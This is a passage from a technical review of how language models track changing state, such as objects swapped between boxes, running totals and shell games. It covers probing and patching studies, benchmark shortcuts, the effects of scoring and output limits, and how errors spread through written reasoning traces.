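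Suppose three boxes hold A, B and C, and the contents of boxes 1 and 2 are swapped, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The order becomes BAC, BCA, ACB and finally CAB. A network that worked step by step would carry out one swap per layer and reach CAB at the fourth layer. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of this in any model. They also found no sign of a method that handles the whole sequence in the same few layers regardless of its length, although such a method exists for three objects.

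Some models learned the associative algorithm, the pairwise combination described earlier. The first layer combines swap 1 with swap 2 and, at the same time, swap 3 with swap 4. Both pairs happen to move every object one box to the left, with the object in box 1 going round to box 3. The second layer combines these two shifts into a shift of two places, which turns ABC into CAB. The model does not use the state after three swaps, ACB, to find the answer.

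Other models first narrowed the options using parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Four swaps is an even number, so the result can be only three of the six orders: ABC, BCA and CAB. These models worked out the overall parity in their early layers, then used pairwise combination to choose among the remaining orders.

To tell the methods apart, researchers ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first update. Working one layer at a time, they copied the hidden states for the first few positions from the original run into the altered one and recorded how many positions they had to restore to recover the original answer. The effect of the first update should spread one position further with each layer if a network works step by step, and should double its reach with each layer if the network combines updates in pairs. The results roughly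 matched the doubling pattern. Models that used parity also had a middle region where restoring the states recovered part of the answer but left its parity wrong.

In the second kind of model, a probe could read the parity from early layers, whereas in the purely associative kind parity became readable only at the last layer or not at all. The models that used parity also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd updates. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favored odd updates at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative model. According to the study, a model using one of these methods must show the corresponding pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove the exact method.

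Small differences in training could determine which method a model learned. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had first been trained on ordinary text and the parity method if they had not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Changing only the order of the training examples was sometimes enough to switch a model from one method to the other. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences were all perfect at 25 updates. Only the two that had learned the associative method could also handle 50, and the other three used parity.

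Transformers can also learn something closer to step-by-step working. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a 12-layer model trained from scratch on short programs in which variables take their values from other variables, as in b = 8, q = b, z = q. Finding a variable's value meant following up to four assignments, and the model got more than 99.9% right. When the researchers patched in a different starting number, they could follow it from line to line over successive layers.

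That model reached some correct answers by following the assignments and others by a shortcut. Early in training, it favored the number on the first or second line, which was enough for 56% accuracy, and further training never fully removed this shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was on line 1, the first layer moved that number directly to the answer position.

### Pretrained models and the boxes

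Most language models never receive training of this kind. Whatever ability they have to track objects is a by-product of learning from ordinary text and code. Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined three such models, CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They used the boxes format and ended each prompt with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of their probes used the hidden state at the final "the".

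If the model kept track of the whole arrangement while reading, probes should be able to recover every object's location from its activations. For each of 100 possible objects, Tang and colleagues trained a global probe to predict which of the seven boxes held it, if any, and a local probe to predict only whether it was in the box named in the query. Counting only objects mentioned in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). The local probes came close to 90% (chance was about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

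A probe at the last token, which comes after the query, could miss a full arrangement that the model may have represented earlier in the text. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in each operation, where a model that updated as it read should represent that box's new contents. These probes were 88% accurate for CodeLlama-13B, but accuracy is misleading here because most objects are absent from most boxes. The probes identified only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted to be there were correct. At the end of the query, the corresponding figures were 63% and 57%.

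Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model updates the box's contents step by step after the query, applying the relevant operations one layer at a time. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Both were most readable at about the same layers, though the earlier contents were less clear. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant pieces in parallel once the query identifies the box. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in mental arithmetic, where the meaningful computation happened in the late layers and only at the last token.

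A substantial limitation of these results is that the models often answered incorrectly in the setup used to study them. Tang and colleagues probed the models on the bare text, without instructions or examples. CodeLlama-13B then gave the complete contents correctly for only 13% of non-empty boxes that one operation had affected. Llama-3.1-70B was right for 29% of boxes affected by one operation, including empty ones, but for 91% when the prompt contained two solved examples. The layer-by-layer analysis reduced this problem by using only items that the models had answered correctly. Still, a model may work differently when a good prompt makes it reliable, and Tang and colleagues saw signs that examples in the prompt change the mechanism.

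### How models remove an object

The model handles an instruction to put an object into a box much as it handles the opening description. "Put the watch into Box 1" is another clause that links an object to a box, and the model finds the watch with a similar circuit, though some of the attention heads differ.

Removal is harder, because the model has to avoid naming an object the text has linked to the box. Tang and colleagues compared how highly CodeLlama-13B ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing that object from a box. The sentence lowered the object's rank relative to other objects, but it also did so, to a lesser degree, when the box was not the one the query asked about.

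Probes found a "removed" signal at two places in the sentence, the object's name and the box number. Erasing the signal at the object's name made the model name the object again, while erasing it at the box number did not. The signal that affected the answer therefore meant roughly "the jar is gone", without specifying which box it had left. This crude rule causes no errors in the standard test because each object occurs only once, so an object removed from its box is in no other box.

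The rule should fail when an object can be removed from one place but still be present in another, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three such situations. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the query is about Box 3. The table gives the share of items on which the model wrongly left the object out, and the share of those errors that disappeared when Tang and colleagues erased the signal.

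| Situation | CodeLlama-13B errors | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text removes the object from a box that never held it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Text removes the object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Studies of a network's internals rarely predict mistakes that nobody had looked for, and these predictions are the paper's best evidence that the account of removal is right for the smaller model. The first of the three situations is the weakest evidence, because a sensible reader told to remove a hat from a box with no hat in it might assume the writer had confused the box numbers. That explanation doesn't apply to the example with the pills.

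The account must be incomplete for Llama-3.1-70B, because a removal signal that ignored both place and order would make the model fail when a removed object comes back, and it handled nearly all of those items correctly. Its 50% repair rate on them is based on a handful of errors at most. The repair was also weakest for CodeLlama-13B in this situation, probably because the model has to track that the "put" came after the "remove", and erasing the removal signal can't provide that information.

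### A swap that names only the boxes

The operations in Tang and colleagues' items name the objects they affect. A swap such as "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only the boxes, so the model can't answer by finding the last sentence that mentions an object. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines this case in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the model must say what is in Box R after the swap.

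Oh and Demberg patched the hidden states at the end of the swap sentence, where a model that updated the full state would already have the new contents of all three boxes. This had only a limited effect, confined to the box the query was about. Patching the position just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for all the boxes. Information about the sock came directly from the sentence that first mentioned it.

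The study concludes that the model leaves the original pairs as they are and, when asked about Box R, redirects the lookup to Box S and retrieves the sock from the opening description. This is a small version of the backward method from the first example. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of the same size. The circuits in the other models weren't identical. All of the main tests used a single swap, which doesn't require combining two updates, so the study can't show what the models would do with a longer sequence.

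### A value that is present but unused

A model can answer wrongly even when the correct value is readable inside it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied texts in which a variable's value changes but the old value remains in view. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. They then trained probes on dialogues in which people change their preferences. When the model had answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, that probability was 3% to 6%.

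Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to how the model selects the value. After adjusting for prompt length, they found that the share of Qwen's attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher on these failures than on correct answers. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that promoted old values eliminated 38% of the errors, compared with 9% when they removed random heads from the same layers.

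*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about treating this as proof that the model "knew" the answer all along. In six models that tracked a variable through Python programs, a probe could often recover the right value on items the model got wrong. But that value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the scores the model gave to its possible answers. Part of what a probe finds on a failed item may therefore already be visible in those scores.

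### Why the findings differ

The models trained on rearrangements learned to combine updates with one another, while the pretrained models picked out information about the box in the query. Neither group kept a single arrangement and revised it after each update.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording is the main reason. Their operations name the objects, so every word the model may need is already in the text next to a box number, and the model can do much of the task by selecting among these words. In the permutation task, the updates describe only movements, so the model has to compute the order. Oh and Demberg's result weakens this explanation a little, because their swaps named no objects and the models still built no complete new state. Their result is not conclusive, because the answer still appeared in the opening description and there was only one swap to apply.

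Training probably matters more. Li, Guo and Andreas gave their models feedback on the current order at each of 100 positions, in 900,000 sequences per task. Ordinary text seldom requires anything similar. Their Pythia models were first pretrained on ordinary text, so pretraining doesn't prevent models from learning pairwise combination, but there is little evidence that pretraining alone is enough. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B almost never combined two rearrangements correctly when answering directly, which suggests that even a fairly recent model may have no general procedure for this. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models also use the methods they found for situations described in everyday language.

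The 2021 claim has to be treated separately because BART and T5 are built differently from Llama. When Llama processes "the first beaker has 2 green", it computes the hidden states for those words before it reaches the instructions, and later text can't change them. Those hidden states therefore can't encode the beaker's final contents, whereas in T5 they could. If Llama kept an updated state, it would have to be stored later in the text, where Tang and colleagues looked and did not find it.

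### What a correct direct answer shows

A correct direct answer shows that the model combined the information needed for that query, or that it used a shortcut that happened to work. It is weak evidence that the model passed through the intermediate states, or that it could have answered about the other boxes. The model may still have done real computation. Pairwise combination is a sound algorithm for finding the correct state, and a grader would be wrong to mark it down for not updating step by step.

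Direct answers reveal much more about a model's method when the candidate methods would give different answers to the test items. Two boxes that each contain a pill distinguish a model that tracks places from one that detects only that a pill is gone. Sequences twice as long as those in training distinguished the two kinds of GPT-2 model. Such tests matter most for closed models, which outside researchers can't probe or patch. For example, GPT-5.2's high score for direct answers on Hou and colleagues' running totals can't show whether the model applied the changes one by one or added them up.

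## How shortcuts, instructions and scoring change the result

Most studies of state tracking report the share of correct answers. That figure can overstate tracking ability, because a solver can often find the answer without tracking anything. It can also understate it, because a model that works out the state correctly may reply in a form that the scoring rejects. These errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about whether a model can track state.

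### Boxes that no operation touched

In the boxes format, each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so after one operation a model that copies the opening description is still right about at least five boxes, or 71%. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the format to expose this shortcut, which they had found in the beaker experiment of Li, Nye and Andreas.

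The contents of 62.7% of the beakers had stayed the same. Another 24.9% had become empty, which could be worked out from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker". Kim and Schuster scored these two easy groups separately from the rest. The probe in that experiment was right on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the others, which made up 12.4% of the data.

Kim and Schuster's own test has no operation that empties a box regardless of its contents. Each of its 2,200 scenarios has twelve operations and 91 questions, which cover every box at the start and after each operation. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster group the results by how many operations affected the box and by whether its contents differ from those at the start. The second grouping is needed because a box can gain an object and then lose it, in which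 case copying the opening description gives the right answer.

They also compare the models with a random guesser that is harder to beat than blind chance, because it names up to three objects only from those that appeared in the same clause as the box. If the text puts an apple in Box 2 and later moves a book there, the guesser picks only from the apple and the book. A model has to beat this guesser to show that it does more than associate objects with boxes.

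The 2023 results are dated, but they show differences that an average score would have hidden. Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, scored high on boxes whose final contents matched their initial contents and close to zero on the others. GPT-3 also mostly repeated the opening description, and it made more errors as operations accumulated. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat the guessing baseline. After seven operations on the same box, it still gave the full contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

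In a follow-up comparison, the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on code, all beat the GPT-3 models. One of the GPT-3.5 models had no training on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. Kim and Schuster concluded that training on code helps, although OpenAI had disclosed too little about the models to rule out other causes.

Training on the task produced high scores, but they depended on the form of the items. T5, a small model, became almost perfect on new items like those it had trained on. When its training items had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of longer items right. When the wording also changed, it did no better than the guesser.

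Adding objects can make a task easier to answer without tracking any changes. Rezaee and colleagues expected LinearWorld to be harder with five people in the line than with three, but accuracy did not fall. They attribute this to the query, which concerns two people picked at random and, in the longer line, more often involves a pair whose order has not changed. Counting the reversed pairs supports this explanation. Swapping two people who stand d places apart reverses the order of 2d − 1 pairs. With three people, a random swap reverses 5/9 of the pairs on average, so answering from the starting order is right 44% of the time. With five people, it reverses 3/10 of the pairs on average, so the same method is right 70% of the time.

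Llama 3 70B scored 72% on the five-person version after one swap when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, but 50% when Rezaee and colleagues chose only pairs whose order had changed. After two swaps, the scores were 86% and 56%. This control is also flawed, because there are only two possible answers and a solver can score 100% by always reversing the starting order. The models evidently did not use this shortcut, but a model trained on such items might.

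### Answering from the last mention

If every update names an object and its new place, the last sentence about the object contains the answer. This is a problem for *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, which found human-level accuracy in a model with 410 million parameters. In one of its stories, a woman puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where the coin is, and the correct answer is the basket, the last place the text gives for it. Choosing the last place given for the object also works for the paper's other printed examples.

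The study controlled for recency by varying which object the question was about, so that the relevant sentence could come early or late in the story. But a model that simply uses the last sentence mentioning that object would succeed in either case. Another control replaced the objects with invented words or unlikely things such as a cathedral, and accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. That rules out guesses based on where people usually keep keys or books, but a last-mention rule would pass this control too.

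The Lights task of Rezaee and colleagues has a similar weakness. Each switch turns the lights in certain rooms on or off, so a room's state depends only on the last press that affects it. With written steps, Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, answered 78% of Lights items correctly after ten presses. It scored 41% on LinearWorld after ten swaps. Chance is 50% on both tasks.

Kim and Schuster tried to block such lookups with an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without naming them, so the model has to work out what the first box held. text-davinci-003 still beat the guesser when there were few operations, but its lead shrank rapidly as the number grew. Even a rule that ignores places can succeed on a standard test. The removal signal in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* did so as long as each object occurred only once.

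### A shell game with identical cups

Vision-language models accept images or video as well as text, and an object's appearance in a video can reveal the answer. The Perception Test, a collection of videos for evaluating these models, includes clips in which someone hides an object under a cup and shuffles the cups. Liu and Lee (2026) examined the 189 cup clips in the collection's test set in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* Some of the cups were transparent and others looked different from their neighbors, so a model could pick out the right one from a single frame.

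Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model when the study began, scored 80% on the full dataset. It scored 36% on the 107 questions that remained after Liu and Lee removed clips with such cues. It scored 31% on the 65 with exactly three cups and at least one swap, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

Liu and Lee then made VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos, half with cups and half with face-down cards. Three identical objects swap places five times in about twelve seconds. Once the shuffling starts, no single frame shows which object is the target or which two are changing places, so a model has to follow the motion. All the existing models they tested scored near chance. Most were almost perfect on videos with no swaps, but a single swap lowered their accuracy substantially. The models did no better than a coin toss even with two cups, where they only had to work out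 whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

The study shows convincingly that appearance had inflated the earlier scores. It is weaker evidence that the models can't track state, because they may not have perceived the updates. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash listed swaps and reasoned correctly from them, but the listed swaps were not the ones in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near chance on VET-Bench but 56% on another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, where arrows drawn on the frames show each swap. Some models also sample only about one frame per second, the theoretical minimum for following a two-second swap.

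A test with no swaps can't reveal this kind of failure, since it contains no updates to misperceive, but models can still fail it by inventing swaps. When Liu and Lee asked the Gemini 3 models where the ball was at the end of a video without swaps, the models often made up a long series of them. They were almost always right when asked where it was at the start.

Liu and Lee raised accuracy on the shell game to 91% by having Molmo2, an open model trained extensively to follow objects through video, write down the target's coordinates every half second before answering. Molmo2 could already produce such coordinates and needed only 300 text examples to learn to base its answer on them. With this method, the model follows one object from frame to frame, so it never has to identify a swap or combine it with the previous one.

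### Sixteen tokens and a single number

In Hou and colleagues' running-totals test, much of the result depends on how the model has to reply. The main prompt ends with "Respond with ONLY the final number." The reply can't exceed 16 tokens, and it counts as correct only if it contains exactly one whole number and that number is right. Under these rules, the 18 models averaged 31.7%, as reported earlier, on 60 items with three, five or seven updates. They averaged 84.9% on separate items that required a single addition or subtraction, and every model did better on those.

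With replies limited to 16 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14. The limit cut off all of Sonnet's replies and 45 of Opus's. When Hou and colleagues reran the prompts with a limit of 512 tokens and took the last number in each reply as the answer, both models scored 60 out of 60.

The table shows the number of correct replies from all 18 models, out of 1,080, under both scoring rules.

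| Prompt and output limit | Exactly one number, and correct | Last number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt, 16 tokens | 342 (31.7%) | 355 (32.9%) |
| Main prompt, 512 tokens | 342 (31.7%) | 550 (50.9%) |
| Reworded instructions, 16 tokens | 430 (39.8%) | 449 (41.6%) |
| Prompt asking for steps, 512 tokens | 2 (0.2%) | 950 (88.0%) |

Under the one-number rule, the larger limit doesn't help, because a reply that includes working nearly always contains several numbers. The prompt that asks for steps therefore gives the worst result under this rule and the best under the other.

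Four models account for 191 of the 195 additional correct replies that the larger limit produced under the last-number rule. They are the two Claude models, Falcon3-3B and Qwen3-4B, which often wrote more than a number although the prompt told them not to. If one leaves these four out, accuracy is 39% under the main protocol and 85% when the prompt asks for steps. The benefit of written steps is therefore real, and truncation explains only a small part of it. (The prompt that asks for steps also tells the model to put its answer on the last line, and the study can't separate the effects of the two instructions.)

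Rewording the instructions while keeping the 16-token limit raised Opus 4.5 from 14 correct answers to 52. On a separate set of 30 items, Sonnet 4.5 got none right with the original wording and 27 with a more casual wording. Accuracy also depends on the choice of items. GPT-4.1-mini's varied by 40 percentage points across four batches of 15 from the same generator.

On long sequences, models failed mainly by giving the wrong number, not by using the wrong reply format. Accuracy fell from 44.4% after three updates to 0.8% after 100, and from 50 updates onward no model got more than two out of 20 right. At 100 updates, 326 of the 360 replies contained only one number, and it was wrong.

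### Controls for reading out a value

Hou and colleagues also tested whether models could report a value that had not changed. They made pairs of items that each list twelve people and ask about one, two or four of them. In the tracking version, two updates affect each person in the query. The readout version tests retrieval amid distractions. It has the same starting values and number of operations, but the updates go to other people, so the correct answer is the starting value.

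Accuracy was 9 to 28 percentage points higher on readout than on tracking, depending on how many people the query covered. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 readout items right but only 4 of 60 tracking items, which is good evidence that it struggled with updating. GPT-5.2 got every item of both types right. Average readout scores were still only 38% to 52%, mainly because of truncation.

Some smaller models also failed at retrieval even when their replies had the right format. The nine models that the researchers ran locally gave 95 single-number replies to readout queries about one person, and 86 were wrong. Errors in updating can't fully explain these models' low tracking scores, since they could not reliably report a value that had not changed.

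The same experiment accidentally showed how much an instruction matters. The first version used plural wording even for questions about one person, and Llama 3.2 3B returned several numbers on all 40 of those items. Hou and colleagues changed the wording to the singular and repeated the runs.

When Kim and Schuster asked Flan-T5 to describe all seven boxes, it often described only the first, so they asked it about one box at a time. GPT models, however, did worse with that format. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* reports that smaller models strayed from the required format or left boxes out.

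Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of reading replies. The study of short stories gave each model two continuations, in which the character later takes the object from either the right place or a wrong one, and checked which continuation the model gave the higher probability. On this test, where chance is 50%, Pythia models scored between 53.5% and 89.6%, depending on their size. When they had to name the place, they did no better than chance. For OLMo 2, another open model family, training to follow instructions raised accuracy on the naming task by up to 52 points but did not improve accuracy on the comparison. This training seems to have improved how the models answered more than how well they tracked objects.

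### Direct answers that contain steps

A loose output limit can cause the opposite error, where a model writes out its steps but its score is taken for a direct-answer score. Rezaee and colleagues compared prompts that did and did not ask for reasoning, and measured the correlation between reply length and the number of updates. For GPT-4o it was 0.91 when they asked for reasoning and 0.85 when they did not, while for GPT-3.5 it was close to zero in both cases. GPT-4o evidently wrote out its steps either way, so its 100% on LinearWorld after ten swaps is probably not a direct-answer score, even though the prompt did not ask for steps.

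Hou and colleagues guarded against this with the 16-token limit. They set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none" and found no reasoning tokens in any saved reply. They acknowledge that a reply with one number doesn't rule out hidden computation.

### What an order-free sum leaves out

The answers in Hou and colleagues' test are sums, like Leo's score in the earlier example, so a solver can add up the changes in any order without knowing anyone else's score or any intermediate total. But copying the starting value never works, because the generator excludes items where the total in the query stays the same or returns to its starting value.

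The drawback is that the test can't distinguish a model that tracks the scores from one that collects the numbers and adds them. Accuracy was 52.4% when one update affected the person in the query and 18.2% when four or more did, but a model that is unreliable at mental addition would show the same decline. The single-step items check only that a model can do one addition, not several in a row. A plain list of numbers to add would have been a closer control. A high score also wouldn't show that a model can handle swaps, which are a level higher in the hierarchy described earlier.

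Rezaee and colleagues measured the effect of this difference using a variant of LinearWorld in which people move a given number of units left or right instead of swapping places. With three people, ten updates and no request for reasoning, Llama 3 70B scored 88% on the moves and 56% on the swaps. With written steps and five updates, GPT-3.5 scored 86% on the moves and 46% on the swaps. The researchers read the replies and found that models gathered all of one person's moves and added them up out of sequence. The models also only had to say who was to the left of whom, so a slightly wrong sum often still gave the right answer.

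### One problem in two wordings

LinearWorld and HandSwap pose the same underlying problem, with three things in three places. An update in LinearWorld names the people who move, whereas one in HandSwap names the people who hold the objects and so serve as the places. Llama 3 8B failed LinearWorld even with no updates, but it answered every HandSwap item without updates correctly. Its trouble with LinearWorld therefore began with the wording or the form of the query.

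Raw scores on the two tasks are hard to compare because guessing gets 50% in one and 33% in the other. A simple correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. After two swaps, and with no request for reasoning, Llama 3 70B scored 54% in LinearWorld and 58% in HandSwap. These look alike, but the corrected values are 0.08 and 0.37. After ten swaps with written steps, it scored 84% and 62%, or 0.68 and 0.43, so LinearWorld was now the easier of the two.

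Each score is based on 50 items, so the margin of error is up to about 14 points either way and small differences mean little. The comparison also does not test wording alone, because LinearWorld queries concern the relation between two people, while HandSwap queries concern a single object. StateBench does, however, also show a gap between text formats. Agreement across wordings is more informative, and GPT-4o scored at least 90% on both tasks at every length.

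### The correlation with function calling

Hou and colleagues checked their scores against the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of how well models use outside programs, sometimes over several turns. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how the two tests rank every pair of models. It ranges from −1 if the tests disagree on every pair to 1 if they agree on every pair.

Across 18 models, scores on the running totals correlated with the overall leaderboard score at 0.45 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.84). The correlation was 0.72 for the single-step arithmetic items and 0.63 for the running totals when models were asked to write out their steps. With so few models, none of the differences from the main protocol was clearly distinguishable from zero. The association therefore gives no reason to think that tracking in particular matters for function calling, since differences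 in general ability could produce the same pattern.

Truncation affects this result too. When Hou and colleagues left out the three Anthropic models, the gap between the running totals and the arithmetic items disappeared.

In *WMF-AM*, an earlier version of the project, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim. They tested 20 open models and reported that the probe predicts agent performance with a correlation of 0.612. They identified cumulative tracking, rather than single-step arithmetic, as the main source of difficulty. The two correlations come from different sets of models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the later version's more cautious reading is better supported, because that version includes the comparison with arithmetic.

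### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a state-tracking score only if the report gives:

- the accuracy with no updates, and the accuracy by how many updates affected the item in the query;
- the chance level, and the scores of simple solvers that ignore the updates or answer from the last mention;
- whether the order of the updates can change the answer;
- the exact prompt, the output limit and any reasoning setting, along with whether the replies in fact contained written steps;
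- the rule for extracting the answer, and how many replies hit the limit or contained no usable answer;
- the model version and the number of items behind each figure.

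## What a written trace shows, and how errors in it spread

Checking a model's written reasoning usually takes judgment. A solution can follow many acceptable routes, and annotators can disagree about which step is wrong, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a faulty step may also look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step a checker rejects may come after the one that introduced the error.

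State-update traces largely avoid both problems, because the current state and the next operation determine the correct next line. If the arrangement is BACD and the instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, the next line has to be BCAD.

### Correct, coherent and relied on

A written step is correct if it matches the true state at that point. It is coherent if it follows from the previous written state and the operation in the problem, even if that previous state is wrong. The model relies on the step if changing it would change the answer.

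The earlier four-box example shows how one of the first two properties can hold without the other. Suppose a model gets the first swap right, then swaps boxes 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 3.

| Operation | True state | Written state | Correct | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap boxes 1 and 2 | BACD | BACD | yes | yes |
| swap boxes 2 and 3 | BCAD | BADC | no | no |
| swap boxes 1 and 4 | DCAB | CADB | no | yes |

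The model applied the last swap properly, but to the wrong arrangement. Swapping boxes 1 and 4 in BADC gives CADB, so if the model had written DCAB on the last line, that line would have been correct but not coherent. Such a line would suggest that the model found the state some other way, perhaps by going back to the list of swaps.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made similar distinctions in *Faith and Fate* when they checked GPT models' working on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. They called a wrong computation on correct inputs a local error, as in the second line of the table, and a correct computation on a wrong input a propagation error, as in the third. A right value from a faulty computation was a restoration error, as DCAB would have been.

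If a model writes down every state, the first incorrect line is always where it went wrong, because the line before it is correct and a correct update would have produced another correct line. If the model covers three swaps in one line, a checker can tell that the mistake lies among the three but not which swap caused it.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models trained on grade-school math problems whose working a program can check. Depending on the condition, between 0.5% and 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. None of those traces failed the arithmetic check, but some referred to the wrong quantity, used a quantity too early or redefined one.

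The correctness and coherence of a trace don't show whether the model relied on a given step. A model could write a flawless trace but compute its answer separately, and the text would look the same. To find out, a researcher has to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

### Which errors later steps can erase

A swap can be undone, so it can't turn two different arrangements into the same one. Once a written state is wrong, coherent swaps therefore keep it wrong to the end, with the same number of wrong boxes. After the second line of the faulty trace, the written state matches the true state only at box 1, where both have B. The last swap moves B to box 4 in both states, and three boxes are still wrong.

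The query "what is in box 4?" therefore gets the right answer, B, even though the trace contains a mistake. How often this happens depends on the mistake. With four boxes, skipping a swap leaves two boxes wrong, so a query about one randomly chosen box would miss the mistake 50% of the time. Swapping a wrong pair that shares one box with the right pair, as in the example, leaves three boxes wrong, and the query would miss the mistake 25% of the time. Swapping the other two boxes instead leaves all four wrong, so the query would never miss it. A query about the whole state catches all of these mistakes, unless a second mistake undoes the first.

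*Can You Follow Me?* (2023), which tests how well ChatGPT keeps track of boxes and keys, includes an example that shows how much the scoring rule matters. An answer with three of four facts right scores 75% if each fact counts separately and zero if the whole state has to match.

Partial credit also rewards guessing. If five people have changed rooms many times, a random arrangement puts one of them in the right room on average. Lee tested models on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models that never got a whole document right placed an average of 0.6 to 1.2 people correctly per document. Answering every time that nobody had moved would have averaged 1.4.

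Unlike a swap, an overwrite can erase an earlier error. If x is 4 but a model writes 5, the instruction x = 2 makes both the written and the true value 2. But if y = x comes before the overwrite, it copies the wrong value to y. An increment such as x = x + 3 preserves the error, as a swap does, because the written value is still one too high. Two tasks that demand the same accuracy at each step can therefore give different final scores, because one of them erases old mistakes.

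In Lee's system, a language model reads events and an exact register combines them, so one misread event can make every later state wrong if nothing erases the error. In one run of 43,687 events, the model misread event 278. Every later update was exact, but the state was wrong from that event to the end, at 43,410 positions. Lee also had two 4-billion-parameter models read the 1,000-swap documents for the register. One misread one of 4,950 events and got one document wrong, and the other misread two of 5,000 and got two wrong.

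### Four kinds of error

The first incorrect line in a trace usually gives some evidence of what went wrong. All the examples in the table except the last start from BACD and the instruction to swap boxes 2 and 3. The last example concerns the end of the trace.

| Error | How it shows in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread operation | the line is what a different operation would have produced | BADC |
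| Wrong update | the boxes named in the operation have the wrong contents | BCCD |
| Miscopied state | a box that the operation does not name has changed | BCAB |
| Wrong final readout | the last state is right but the answer does not match it | the trace ends in DCAB, but the answer for box 3 is C |

The model can also make a copying error by starting from an old line. If it applies the last swap to BACD, the state after step 1, it gets DACB and loses the second swap. A checker can detect this by applying the operation to each earlier state.

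A checking program can locate the error with certainty, but the cause must be inferred. BADC could come from a misread instruction or from two copying mistakes that happen to look like a swap. The trace is more informative if the model restates each operation. "Swap 3 and 4: BADC" points to a misreading, and "swap 2 and 3: BADC" to a faulty update. In the four-box task in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), every line repeats the swap and gives each box's number and contents. The format can also affect performance. In Xin's pilot tests with five unlabeled boxes, small models got almost no steps right.

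Wrong readouts seem rare when the format is this strict. When Xin's models continued from a planted wrong state, their answer contradicted the last line they wrote in at most 2% of cases, and they returned to the true states in at most 6%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example of a model making an error while sorting a row of numbers by swapping neighbors. Starting from 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, the model says it will swap the second and third numbers, which should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but it writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. No single swap produces that row, so a misread swap can't explain the error. The model then swaps the third and fourth numbers and writes 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, which follows from the row it just wrote but is still incorrect. The study describes this as losing track of positions. The two written rows are the two correct rows in reverse order, so the model may have applied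 the second swap too early.

Guo, Wu and Yiu sorted a sample of 2,847 failed traces from twelve models by type of error. In 35% of them the model misplaced elements, and in 27% it chose the right operation but carried it out wrongly. Another 21% stopped before reaching the target, 11% went in circles, and 6% contained impossible states. These shares don't carry over directly to the boxes task, because the sample mixes eight tasks, including some from software engineering and web navigation, and because in the sorting task the model chooses its own moves, so it can stop early or go in circles.

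### The arithmetic of length

Suppose each step is coherent with probability p, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that no later step erases them. The chance of an error-free trace with k steps is then

pᵏ.

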